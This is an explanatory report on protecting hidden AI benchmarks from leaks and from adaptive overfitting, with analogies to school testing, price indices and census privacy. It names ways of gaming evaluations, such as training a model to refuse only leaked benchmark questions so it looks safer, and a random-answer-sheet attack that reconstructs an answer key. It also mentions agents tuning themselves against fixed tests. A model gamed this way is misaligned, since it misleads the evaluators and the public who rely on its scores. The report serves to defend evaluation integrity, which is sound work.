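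No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke its promise. The released version of o3 solved about 10 percent of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This lower score is weak evidence of a leak, because Epoch tested a different version of the model, with less computing power and a different selection of problems. OpenAI could also have used the problems to choose which version of a model to release, without training on them.

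FrontierMath was a held-out test for Google's and Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's. Readers of the December announcement couldn't have known that, even though the comparison between o3 and its rivals depended on it. Withholding the solutions to a set of 50 problems from OpenAI was a sensible fix. If a model does much better on the problems its developer owns than on equally hard ones with withheld solutions, the developer's access probably helped it. With only 50 problems, though, the comparison can detect only a large advantage.

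A government that pays for its own test avoids this conflict. It may still need a company to write the questions.

### Who wrote DualChem

DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that could help either a legitimate researcher or someone trying to cause harm. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, released the results in October 2026 as the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. Chemistry experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). CAISSI and other government specialists advised on the scope and how to classify the questions.

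Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government also chose the test's subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). He said it was important that models had never seen the questions and that "the data is held out". Scale does business with the companies whose models the test measures, which raises the question of who can see the data.

Meta, a Scale customer, paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in the company, according to the Chinese financial news service 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Scale's chairman and co-founder, is Meta's chief AI officer, according to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026). The lack of votes limits Meta's formal control, but Wang still chairs the board of the company that wrote the test while leading AI at one of the companies being tested.

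Scale has ties to other developers too. Its current chief executive came from Google's cloud business (Dina, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, 2026). In December 2026 Business Insider reported job cuts in the Scale team that refines models for AI labs. Faisal's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (2026), which relays that story, lists OpenAI and Google among those labs. It is unclear how much business the two still give Scale, since both were reportedly winding down their work with it after Meta invested in 2025. But Scale confirmed in its statement about the cuts that it still has "AI lab" customers.

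Nobody has reported a leak from DualChem, and Scale has a strong commercial reason to prevent one, because a leak would damage its testing business. But a leak could happen without anyone copying the file. If the same chemists write test questions for the government and training examples for a developer, the training examples may closely resemble the test. That would be distributional contamination, and the chemists might not notice they had caused it.

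A developer could also use leaked questions to make its model look safer. Scale found that models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered anyway. The developer could train its model to refuse those 600 questions but leave it just as willing to answer others like them.

The government could not have screened out Scale's tie to Meta, because the partnership dates from February 2025, four months before Meta announced its investment in the company. CAISSI could protect itself by requiring its partners to report any change of ownership and reserving the right to take the questions back. It could also require Scale to keep the people who work on the test apart from those who sell training data. Neither Sehwag nor Fenkell mentions such terms in describing the project.

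Scale has already tested about 30 models on DualChem. It also had people with chemistry degrees answer questions with and without a model's help, and the help raised their scores from about 32 percent to 48 percent. If those questions came from the benchmark, the participants have seen part of it as well.

### The servers that receive the questions

An evaluator can run a downloadable model like GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Most leading American models run only on servers that the developer or one of its cloud partners controls, so the evaluator has to send every question to those servers. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Simone Balloccu and colleagues estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through their web interfaces.

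The evaluator doesn't send the answer key, but a developer with capable staff and a stronger model could work out many of the answers. Developers usually promise business customers not to train on their data, but evaluators can't check this from outside, and logs kept for security may hold the questions anyway. A secret test of closed models is therefore strictly secret only until it is first used. After that, its secrecy depends on the developer keeping its promise.

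Running a private test affects American and Chinese developers differently. If CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the model's developer, Z.ai, learned nothing about the private coding test. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic or a cloud company hosting Claude must have received the questions. Reusing the test could give Anthropic's next model an advantage that Z.ai's would not have.

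Evaluators also find it hard to hide who they are while protecting their questions. They can stay anonymous by using an ordinary customer account, but then only the standard data terms apply. A special agreement can require the developer to delete every prompt, but the developer then knows which account to watch.

The cloud company that stores the questions could also leak them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing to government agencies, and all three develop AI models or own stakes in companies that do. Their contracts restrict access to customers' files, and no known leak of a government AI test has come from a cloud host. A secure enclave, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it, can further limit what the host sees.

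### How statisticians hide a price sample

Price statisticians also have to hide part of what they measure. In the 1950s French law tied the minimum wage to a price index of 213 items, and the list was public. In 1956 and 1957 the finance minister, Paul Ramadier, cut taxes on goods in the index and subsidised them, holding it below the level that would have triggered a wage rise. The recorded prices were real, but the index no longer tracked prices in general.

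Statistical agencies now publish the categories they track but keep the specific shops and products secret. Britain's Office for National Statistics names the more than 700 goods and services in its basket but not the shops it visits. At the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, data collectors choose the exact product in each shop partly by chance, with better-selling products more likely to be chosen. The bureau replaces about a quarter of its sample each year. An AI evaluator could copy much of this by publishing the test's subjects and a few example questions, drawing the actual questions at random from a larger pool, and retiring some after each round.

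The comparison fails in one important respect, because the shop usually knows that it is in the sample. The collector comes back to price the same product, and the agency depends on the shop's cooperation. Secrecy therefore protects the index only from outsiders, but the index includes so many prices that one shop can barely move it. If 20,000 prices count equally and a shop halves one of them, the index falls by 0.0025 percent. An AI model's score depends entirely on that model's answers, so its developer can gain far more from knowing the questions.

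Cheating also costs a shop more than it costs a model developer. To lower the recorded price, a shop normally has to sell the product to real customers at that price, and Ramadier's scheme cost the French treasury money. A developer can train a model on a few hundred leaked questions for almost nothing. The benefit can also carry over to every later model, whereas knowing which products are in the price sample becomes less useful as the agency replaces them.

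The criminal penalties for disclosing confidential American statistical data also apply to contractors who work as an agency's agents, but they cover only respondents' answers, not test questions. Unless Congress writes a similar rule for tests, the protection of DualChem's questions depends largely on the terms of CAISSI's agreements with Scale and with the developers whose models it tests.

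## What happened when public bodies tested pupils and products on hidden questions?

Congress has already written such a rule for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of schoolchildren. Anyone who knowingly discloses its questions without authority can be charged with a felony. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a statistical agency, runs the test, and an independent board of 26 people sets its content and methods. Some of the test's results go back to 1971, according to NCES. NIST has tested face recognition software on hidden photographs for nearly as long as such software has been on sale, and in July 2026 it opened a similar programme for AI models.

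### No pupil sits the whole test

NCES divides each subject's questions into blocks and gives each pupil only a few blocks. NCES's *Example of a BIB Design* ("balanced incomplete block") spreads five blocks over ten booklets. Each booklet holds two blocks, and every possible pair appears once. Each block comes first in two booklets and second in two others, so if pupils tire towards the end, their tiredness affects every block equally.

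Under this design each pupil sees two-fifths of the questions, and two-fifths of the pupils answer each question. A teacher who glanced at one booklet would learn little about the questions it leaves out. For the 2026 round NCES planned to test 2,000 to 3,000 pupils in each state. With 2,500 pupils, about 1,000 would answer each question. If half of them got it right, the standard error of that percentage would be √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, and somewhat more in practice because NAEP picks schools first and then pupils within them. NCES's *Student Test Form and Booklet Block Design* says the whole session takes each pupil about an hour and a half.

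An AI evaluator could split its questions in the same way, so that no developer's servers ever receive all of them, but it would lose some accuracy. NCES knows how hard each block is because hundreds of similar pupils have answered it. An evaluator testing a dozen models knows much less about each block's difficulty, so if two models answered different blocks, the one with the lower score might only have had harder questions.

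After each round, NCES publishes some questions and replaces them with new ones it has already tested. It keeps the rest secret and reuses them so that it can compare rounds. Suppose pupils get 60 percent of the repeated questions right in both rounds but only 55 percent of the new ones. Ability hasn't changed, so the new questions must be harder, and NCES adjusts the scale. This reasoning fails if the repeated questions have leaked. The law therefore lets NCES withhold a question for up to ten years after its first use if the agency plans to reuse it, although members of the public can ask to inspect it in a secure setting.

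The law also forbids federal officials to reward or punish pupils, teachers or schools for their NAEP results. NCES doesn't produce scores for individual pupils or schools, and trained outsiders give the test instead of class teachers. Nobody has much reason to cheat, though pupils may also have little reason to try. The trend is still sound as long as their effort stays about the same from year to year. The lack of individual scores is the hardest part for an AI evaluator to copy, because its readers want to know how particular models scored.

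### Large gains that another test did not confirm

In the 1990s many American states began to reward and punish schools for their results on state tests, and researchers could use NAEP to check the gains. Kentucky paid bonuses to teachers in schools that improved on its test, KIRIS. In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the scores also affected teachers' appraisals and sometimes their pay.

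RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, 1998) examined score gains in Kentucky, and *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) did the same for Texas. Both studies reported the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread around the average, so that readers could compare tests marked on different scales.

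| Test | Years | Gain on the state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, reading, grade 4 | 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Kentucky, mathematics, grade 4 | 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Kentucky, mathematics, grade 8 | 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Texas, reading, grade 4 | 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |

The ranges for Texas cover different ethnic groups. For scale, Klein and colleagues cite a Tennessee experiment in which much smaller classes raised third graders' reading scores by about 0.25. Scores on Kentucky's state test rose three times as much in two years, while its pupils' NAEP reading scores did not change.

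State test scores rose much more than NAEP scores even in fourth-grade mathematics, where Texas's NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations and clearly outpaced the country's. In reading, black pupils in Texas were a full standard deviation behind white pupils on NAEP in 1998, and the gap had grown slightly, while on the state test it was about half as large and shrinking fast. Part of that difference may be an artefact, since some pupils got nearly everything right on the state test and had little room to score higher.

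Klein and colleagues had also given three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But schools' average scores on the state test had almost no relation to their averages on the other three, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.21. With only 20 schools, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily show up as zero, and the schools were not a representative sample of the state. Still, the tests were only a few weeks apart, and it is hard to see why schools' standings would change so much in that time unless something other than general skill was affecting the state test scores.

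Test scores can be inflated without a leak. Texas used new questions every year and published the old ones afterwards, but each version looked much like the last. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that teachers can inflate scores whenever the content, format, style or marking of the next test is predictable. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers credited the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. A government benchmark that refreshed its questions every year but kept the same format would have the same weakness.

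### Inflation or different content?

NAEP and the state tests did not cover quite the same material, which may account for some of the gap. Scores on both tests rise when pupils improve in skills that both cover. State scores rise further if pupils also make extra gains in material that counts for more on the state test, or if they learn its style of question. Total scores can't separate these two effects.

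In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) tried to separate them using Texas pupils' results on individual questions. Differences in skills and format could explain why fourth graders improved faster on the state test, but not the trend among eighth graders. The fourth-grade gaps in Texas are therefore weaker evidence of inflation than they first appear. Jacob also found considerable inflation in several other states, including some with quite different testing systems.

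Even where differences in test content explain the whole gap, the state may have claimed too much. If teachers drop geometry because the test has little of it, pupils do get better at what the test contains, but a headline about better mathematics misleads parents. Koretz told Education Week that even when a test matches the curriculum well, scores mislead if teachers neglect other material that matters for the conclusion people draw. An AI benchmark has the same problem if it is called "cybersecurity" but all its questions are contest puzzles.

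Some researchers doubt that high stakes are to blame. Richard Phelps's *Source of Lake Wobegon* re-examines a 1980s scandal in which a West Virginia doctor found that every state reported scores above the national average. Phelps reasoned that if stakes alone caused inflation, it would be unrelated to lax security or cheating. He concluded that the worst inflation was on tests with low stakes and poor security, which teachers could read in advance. His evidence comes mostly from commercial tests that schools reused for years, so it has little bearing on Texas, where the questions changed annually. But it suggests that an evaluator who lowers the stakes still has to keep the questions secure.

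NAEP has faults too. Schools may leave out some pupils with disabilities or limited English, and a state's average rises if it excludes more weak readers. In Kentucky the excluded pupils made up 3.9 percent of the weighted sample in 1994 and more in 1998. That increase came too late to affect Koretz and Barron's comparison. Wise used the excluded pupils' scores on the state test, the suspect one of the two, to estimate what the 1998 NAEP average would have been at the old exclusion rate.

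NCES now regularly runs a version of this check, in which it works out the NAEP score that corresponds to each state's pass mark (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026). Suppose 40 percent of a state's pupils pass one year and 50 percent pass two years later, on the same test with the same pass mark, while their NAEP scores don't move. The pass mark then corresponds to a lower NAEP score than before, which shows that the state's results have risen faster than NAEP's. An AI evaluator could do the same with a public benchmark by tracking which score on a hidden test corresponds to, say, 80 percent on the benchmark.

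### What the 2025 cuts did to NAEP

In February 2025 the Education Department put the head of NCES, Peggy Carr, on leave with more than two years of her six-year term remaining. In March the department's mass job cuts reduced the agency's staff from roughly 100 to three. Contractors write and administer most of NAEP, so testing could continue, but hardly anyone was left to supervise them.

The testing program has since shrunk. The department cancelled a reading and mathematics test for 17-year-olds, part of a series that began in the 1970s. The last results for that age group date from 2012. In April the governing board dropped about a dozen other tests planned for the years up to 2032, including fourth-grade science and twelfth-grade history. Results from the 2024 tests of twelfth graders came out in September, though people had expected them by early summer.

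The main tests of reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8 survived. The law requires them every two years, which may have helped, although the same law also calls for the test of 17-year-olds, which was cut. Nobody has shown that the cuts distorted a score, but they left fewer state results that can be checked against NAEP. A government that disliked its AI evaluator's findings could also reduce what can be checked by paying for fewer tests.

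### Sealed software at NIST

Unlike NAEP, NIST's face recognition evaluation ranks named products that companies want to sell. NIST has run hidden tests for decades, including a speaker recognition series that it says began in 1996. Its current face recognition programme has been open continuously since 2017.

A company writes its software to fit an interface that NIST publishes. It compiles the program into a form that NIST can run but not easily read, encrypts it, and submits it with the output it got from running the program on a small set of sample images. If NIST's computers produce the same output, both sides know that the program is working properly, which prevents many later disputes. NIST then runs the program on photographs that the company never sees, taken from visa, border and police records.

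For an earlier test on faces in video, NIST published the interface and took public comments for three months, then accepted software in three fixed periods. Companies could therefore object to the rules before they knew their scores. In the current test of whether two photographs show the same person, a company may normally submit new software only once every four months, because each score reveals a little about the hidden images. Companies agree in advance that NIST will publish their results by name, so they can't see their scores before deciding whether to take part.

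NIST has reported both good and bad news from these tests. In 2018 it found that the best program failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches, compared with 4 percent in 2014. A year later it tested 189 programs and found that many wrongly matched photographs of Asian and African American people 10 to 100 times as often as those of white people. Much of the industry disliked the results, and anyone could look up a particular company's figures.

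Taking part in NIST's tests is voluntary, though. Amazon did not submit its face recognition service, which was then one of the most controversial because police forces used it. The service ran in Amazon's cloud and did not fit NIST's procedure. The program a company submits may also differ from the one it sells.

Amazon's reason would apply to most leading AI models today. They need far more computing power than a face-matching program, and their developers guard them closely. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes another arrangement, a Google DeepMind pilot that used cryptographically secure environments to build trust in private benchmarks. In a double-blind test, the developer need not reveal its model and the evaluator need not reveal its questions. If it works at scale, evaluators could have something close to NIST's sealed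 software without asking for a copy of the model.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

On 27 July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data withheld from their developers. The programme belongs to NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not to CAISI, and its subjects have little to do with national security. NIST says the evaluation period began in August.

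A company or laboratory can take part by submitting either a model or a task with a dataset that nobody else can access. Those that submit a task learn how the best models do on it. The NIST road map has four phases but no dates. In the current phase, NIST will accept "a very limited number" of new tests and models while it works out its procedures. It plans to add more in each later phase and hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. It will run models on a first come, first served basis and publish a leaderboard with each model's name, scores and margin of error. It will also name the organisations that submit models and update its summary reports at least once a year, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*.

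By mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. It listed no company entries. Lower scores are better on all three tests. The last column gives the score, calculated from NIST's formulas, that a model would get if it ignored the images.

| Test | What the model must do | Size | Example Model 1 | Ignoring the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
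| Quantum dots (tiny devices that trap single electrons) | Give the probability that an image shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 images | 0.27 | 0.22 at most |
| Human genome | Say whether a list of genetic variants matches an image of DNA data | 10,000 images | 0.5606 | 0.5 |
| Public safety | Say whether three video frames show an incident | 3,000 sets of frames | 0.0688 | 1 |

The example model did worse than blind guessing on two of the three. For quantum dots, NIST averages the squared errors on the three probabilities. A model that always gave each state a probability of one-third would be wrong by two-thirds on the true state and by one-third on each of the others, for an average of (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9)/3, or 0.22. The error is smaller if the correct answer is itself uncertain.

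According to NIST, the genome score is the average of two error rates: how often the model accepts a wrong list and how often it rejects a correct one. A coin toss scores 0.5, and so does a model that always gives the same answer. The example model's margin of error runs from 0.549 to 0.572, so its score is unlikely to be bad luck. Reversing all its answers would have improved the score to 0.44. The model may have misunderstood the question, or there may be a mistake in the scoring. NIST doesn't explain the result on its results page.

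The public safety result looks excellent, but it depends heavily on how NIST weighs false alarms against missed incidents. NIST treats a false alarm as 20 times as bad as a missed incident and assumes that incidents occur 1 percent of the time. The score is therefore the share of incidents missed plus 1,980 times the false alarm rate (20 × 0.99/0.01 = 1,980). With 3,000 trials, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66. If NIST applied its published weights, the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7 percent of incidents. Many people would expect the opposite weighting, because overlooking a fire is usually worse than making a dispatcher look at a picture. Because NIST published the formula, they can object now, before any company has a ranking at stake. The frames also come from scripted videos, which may be easier to judge than real ones.

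The rules still have gaps. The road map sets no limit on how often a developer may enter, whereas the face recognition programme makes companies wait between entries. It also doesn't bar an organisation that supplies a test from entering a model or selling data to another entrant. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, the government's category for sensitive but not secret material, and warns that good scores on a few tasks may not carry over to new ones. The programme's importance will depend on whether leading developers enter. Open models are the easiest for NIST to run in its own isolated system, but anyone else can test them too.

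### Twins of public AI tests

A 1991 study by Koretz and three colleagues examined a large American school district that had switched to a new commercial mathematics test. Third graders' scores fell by about half a school year after the switch, but had recovered four years later. The researchers then gave pupils the old test and found that they scored about half a school year below earlier classes. Pupils had improved at whichever test their teachers were preparing them for.

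AI researchers do something similar by writing a twin of a public test, a set of new questions as close as possible to the originals in content and difficulty. If the match is good, *c* is about zero, and the drop in a model's score from the public test to the twin measures how much it gained from exposure to the public questions.

In 2024 Scale AI, which later wrote DualChem, had people write 1,205 new problems, without help from AI models, to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Scale checked that human solvers found the new set, called GSM1k, about as hard as the original. The largest drop in a model's score from GSM8K to GSM1k was 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 points in a revised version. Some families of models, including Microsoft's Phi and several from the French company Mistral, did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. The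 leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K's wording tended to have larger drops, which supports the view that they had memorised some of it.

Scale tried a looser version with SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs that it released in September 2025. It published 731 tasks based on open-source code and kept back 276 based on code it had obtained from private companies. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 23.1 percent of the public tasks and 14.9 percent of the private ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7 and 17.8 percent. Current models are much stronger, but the comparison shows how to read such results. GPT-5's drop of 8.2 points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but Opus's drop of 4.9 points plausibly could be. The private companies' code may also be harder to repair, so this comparison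 includes *c*, as the one in Texas did.

In 2025, MathArena, a project led by researchers at ETH Zurich, compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils. The 2024 answers had been online long enough for models to learn them. The researchers used human contestants' scores to adjust for differences in difficulty between the two years. Most models scored roughly 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than their results on the 2025 problems would suggest.

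A government evaluator that writes its own questions can do this more simply. It can write 1,000 questions and publish a random half, so that the two halves differ in difficulty only by chance. Microsoft researchers did much the same with MMLU-CF, a general-knowledge test with 10,000 public questions and 10,000 hidden ones. Suppose a model scores 60 percent on both halves of the 1,000-question test, and a year later its successor scores 75 percent on the public half and 66 percent on the hidden half. The standard error of the 9-point gap is about 3 points, so the successor very probably gained from the published questions.

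The 6-point rise on the hidden half is harder to interpret. The successor may be better at the subject, or its developer may have trained it on thousands of similar questions, which would raise its score on both halves. An evaluator can't tell which from a close twin, because it has the same style as the original. Texas had the same problem when it wrote new questions to an old pattern, and people noticed only because NAEP tested reading and mathematics in a different way. An evaluator therefore also needs a hidden test of the same ability in an unfamiliar format, and a way to tell whether a lower score there reflects the format or a weaker model.

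## How can a model be tested and its score published without giving away the questions?

A hidden test is useful only if the evaluator publishes a result, but every exact figure reveals a little about the data behind it. Statistical agencies limit this with disclosure control, a set of methods for keeping published figures from revealing confidential records. A census is the hardest case, because the agency publishes billions of figures about the same people.

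### Rebuilding people from tables

Suppose an agency publishes two tables about a street with three residents. The first shows that their average age is 40 and their median age is 36. The second shows that two of them are female, with an average age of 22. The three ages add up to 120 and the two females' ages to 44, so the man is 76. The median is 36, so one female is 36 and the other is 8. No careful agency would publish averages for three people, but a computer can combine thousands of larger tables in the same way.

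The US Census Bureau tried to reconstruct individual records from its own published figures. In a 2023 paper, John Abowd and colleagues used 34 tables from the 2010 census to rebuild a record for every resident, with the person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70 percent of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the tables alone that the reconstruction was exact. The records had no names, but commercial databases that list names, addresses and ages could supply many of them.

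Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper had objected to an earlier account of this work because the bureau hadn't compared its results with guesswork. They found in a simulation that chance would produce most of the matches. If nearly everyone on a block is white, for instance, guessing "white" is usually right. The 2023 paper partly answers this objection by examining 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity was unusual for their block, for whom such a guess would always fail. It reports that an attacker could infer their answers with 95 percent accuracy. The threat therefore looks real for people who differ from their neighbours and smaller for everyone else.

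### What differential privacy adds

For the 2020 census the bureau adopted differential privacy, which computer scientists had defined in 2006. The agency adds random noise to its figures so that no single record can change them much. Formally, let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be the randomised procedure that produces the published figures. *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

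P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

With *ε* = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11 percent. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy and needs more noise. For a simple count, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/*ε*, which is 1.4 people if *ε* is 1 and 14 people if *ε* is 0.1. The values of *ε* for successive releases add up, so an agency can set a limit on the total and divide it among its tables.

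The bureau kept state populations exact but added noise to the populations of towns and blocks. Alabama sued to stop it in 2021 and lost its first round in court. That year Christopher Kenny and colleagues tested a trial version and found that it would prevent states from drawing districts as equal in population as courts expect. The trial version also tended to undercount racially mixed areas. The final version had less noise, with a total privacy budget (*ε*) of 19.61 for the data used in redistricting. In theory, that budget lets one record change the probability of a result by a factor of more than 300 million, which guarantees almost no privacy. In practice the protection is better, because the bureau divided the budget among many tables, each of which still contains noise.

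A 2024 study by several of the same critics found that the final method was about as accurate as the old one, which swapped some households between areas. The errors were generally no larger than a census's other errors, though they could matter in places with few people. Differential privacy also makes the figures easier to check. The bureau had to keep its swapping rate secret, but it could publish the noise settings and the code, so researchers can allow for the noise in their calculations.

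### Scoring 60 percent with no knowledge

The answer key of a hidden test is like the census records, and each published score is like a table made from them. If a developer could submit two answer sheets that differ on one item, the change in the exact score would reveal the answer to that item. On a yes/no test of 1,000 items, 1,001 such sheets would reveal the whole key.

A developer can learn something useful from far fewer. Suppose it fills in 100 answer sheets at random and receives a score for each. It swaps yes and no on every sheet that scored below half, then answers each item by majority vote among the 100 sheets.

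A random sheet gets about 500 items right, give or take a standard deviation of √1,000/2, or 15.8. After the reversals no sheet is below half, and the average sheet is 15.8 × √(2/π), or 12.6 items, above it. Each sheet is therefore right about 51.3 percent of the time. In a vote among 100 sheets, an average of 51.3 are right on any item, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right with a probability of about Φ(0.25), or 60 percent. Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution below *x*. For *k* sheets and *n* items, the expected accuracy is about

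Φ(√(2*k*/π*n*)).

With 1,000 sheets it would reach 79 percent. The same method would still score 50 percent on new questions, because the developer has learned only about this answer key.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a close variant of this attack, in which the developer discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them. It shows that rounding the scores does not prevent the attack unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√*n*, which is 3 percentage points for 1,000 items. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that questions with more possible answers are harder to exploit.

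A government evaluator tests models and wouldn't accept answer sheets, but a developer can get round that by submitting programs that send each question to one of two models, chosen at random. Allouah and Duchi (2026) used such programs in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* to attack stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each program counts as a new model, and a majority vote among the programs can combine the information from their scores.

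### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Adding noise to every score gives limited protection. If an evaluator used *ε* = 0.1 for each score in the example, the noise would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, almost as large as the existing variation in the random sheets' scores. The attacker would reverse some sheets by mistake but still reach 57 or 58 percent. Two better defences, both from 2015, mainly reduce how often the evaluator reveals anything new.

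With Blum and Hardt's Ladder, the evaluator chooses a step size, say 2 points, and keeps track of the best score published so far. The evaluator scores each new entry privately. If the entry beats the best published score by more than the step, the evaluator publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the old score. If the best published score is 70 and an entry gets 71.5, the developer sees 70 again. If the next entry gets 72.6, the developer sees 72.

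This defeats the attack because most of the 100 sheets never produce a new figure. In a random sequence of 100 scores, only about five set a record, and fewer would do so by the minimum step. The possible error grows with the square root of the number of entries under exact scoring, but only with the logarithm under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real entries from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as the ordinary scores, so honest competitors would have lost little.

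The reusable holdout comes from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. It requires a set of practice questions that the developer can see, drawn from the same pool as the hidden ones. Applied to a test of models, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator scores the model on both the practice questions and the hidden ones.
2. It compares the difference between the scores with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little noise to the comparison.
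3. If the difference is below the threshold, the evaluator returns the practice score, which the developer already knew.
4. If the difference is above it, the evaluator returns the hidden score with some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering and has to write new questions.

A developer whose model scores 80 on the practice questions and 78 on the hidden ones therefore sees 80 and learns only that the two scores are close. If the hidden score is 65, the developer sees something like 65.6 and uses up one unit of the budget. The noise makes the procedure differentially private, with each test question treated like a person's record. No single hidden question can affect the replies much, so a developer can't learn much about any one question, even by adapting to the replies.

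Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on random data. They generated 10,000 random measurements for each of 20,000 imaginary cases, gave each case a random yes/no label, and put half the cases in a holdout set. An analyst who used the holdout both to choose 500 promising measurements and to check the result would report 63 percent accuracy, although the true accuracy could be no better than 50 percent. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy.

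The mathematical guarantees are much weaker than these experiments suggest. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) says that the number of safe uses grows roughly with the square of the number of hidden items. But with the constants in the published proof, an evaluator would need about 1.4 million hidden questions to answer 100 queries to within 10 points with 95 percent confidence, even for a budget of one. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. The Ladder's guarantee for a 1,000-item test similarly allows an error of more than 30 points. An evaluator with a few hundred questions would therefore be relying on the experiments rather than the theorems.

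Under the Ladder, a developer with several accounts gets a separate ladder for each, and the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). A single ladder for everyone avoids this problem but hides the score of any model that doesn't set a record. A government evaluator can't accept that, since the public may most want to know about a model that does badly.

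Governments also publish more than one score per model. A report may give separate scores for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model can set a record on any combination of them. Allouah and Duchi prove that the number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of such scores. They also tested attacks on two leaderboards. One showed only new records on the overall score, while the other showed all the task scores of any entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task. The typical worst gap between scores on the reused questions and on fresh ones was 4.1 points with the first leaderboard and 8.4 with the second. The attacker came first on the reused questions but not on the fresh ones in 49 percent of trials with the first leaderboard and 95 percent with the second. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 entries per trial, far more than any evaluator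 would allow one company.

An evaluator could use one pool of questions to give developers private feedback through the Ladder before launch. It could then take the published score from a second pool, on which each model gets one attempt. Kaggle does something similar, ranking entries on one part of its hidden data during a contest and on another part at the end.

### Years of reuse that did little harm

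Kaggle's two sets of scores also let researchers measure how much damage repeated testing does in practice. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared them across 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Fitting entries to the visible scores should push those scores above the final ones, but the researchers mostly found little gap, typically less than one percentage point even among the top entries.

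Research on image recognition reached a similar conclusion. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested models on new pictures, collected by the same methods as the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures that researchers had been reusing for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet. But it fell least for the newer models, whose developers had had the most time to adapt to the old pictures. The paper concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that reuse was an unlikely cause of the drop.

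Blum and Hardt had suggested that researchers who react only when a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect already using the Ladder. There is strong evidence that honest, ordinary reuse of a large test does little damage, so an evaluator shouldn't discard a good test merely because developers have seen many scores from it.

The evidence is weaker for a government benchmark. Kaggle's test sets were usually large, and one of the competitions that did show a substantial gap had only 90 visible items. Competitors also knew that a second set of questions would decide the prize, so fitting to the first would only have hurt them. A developer whose published score is final has no such reason to avoid it. Automation may also make reuse easier. An AI agent that can test thousands of changes to itself overnight comes much closer to the random-sheet attack than a researcher who tries a few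 a week. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) considers agents that repeatedly test themselves this way on a fixed benchmark, and proposes telling them only whether each change has passed.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that developers commonly tune a model's settings on the test itself. The evidence doesn't settle what happens when they all do this. If every developer gains equally, the ranking may stay the same even though all the scores are too high, but a developer that tunes much more than its rivals could still move up.

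### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

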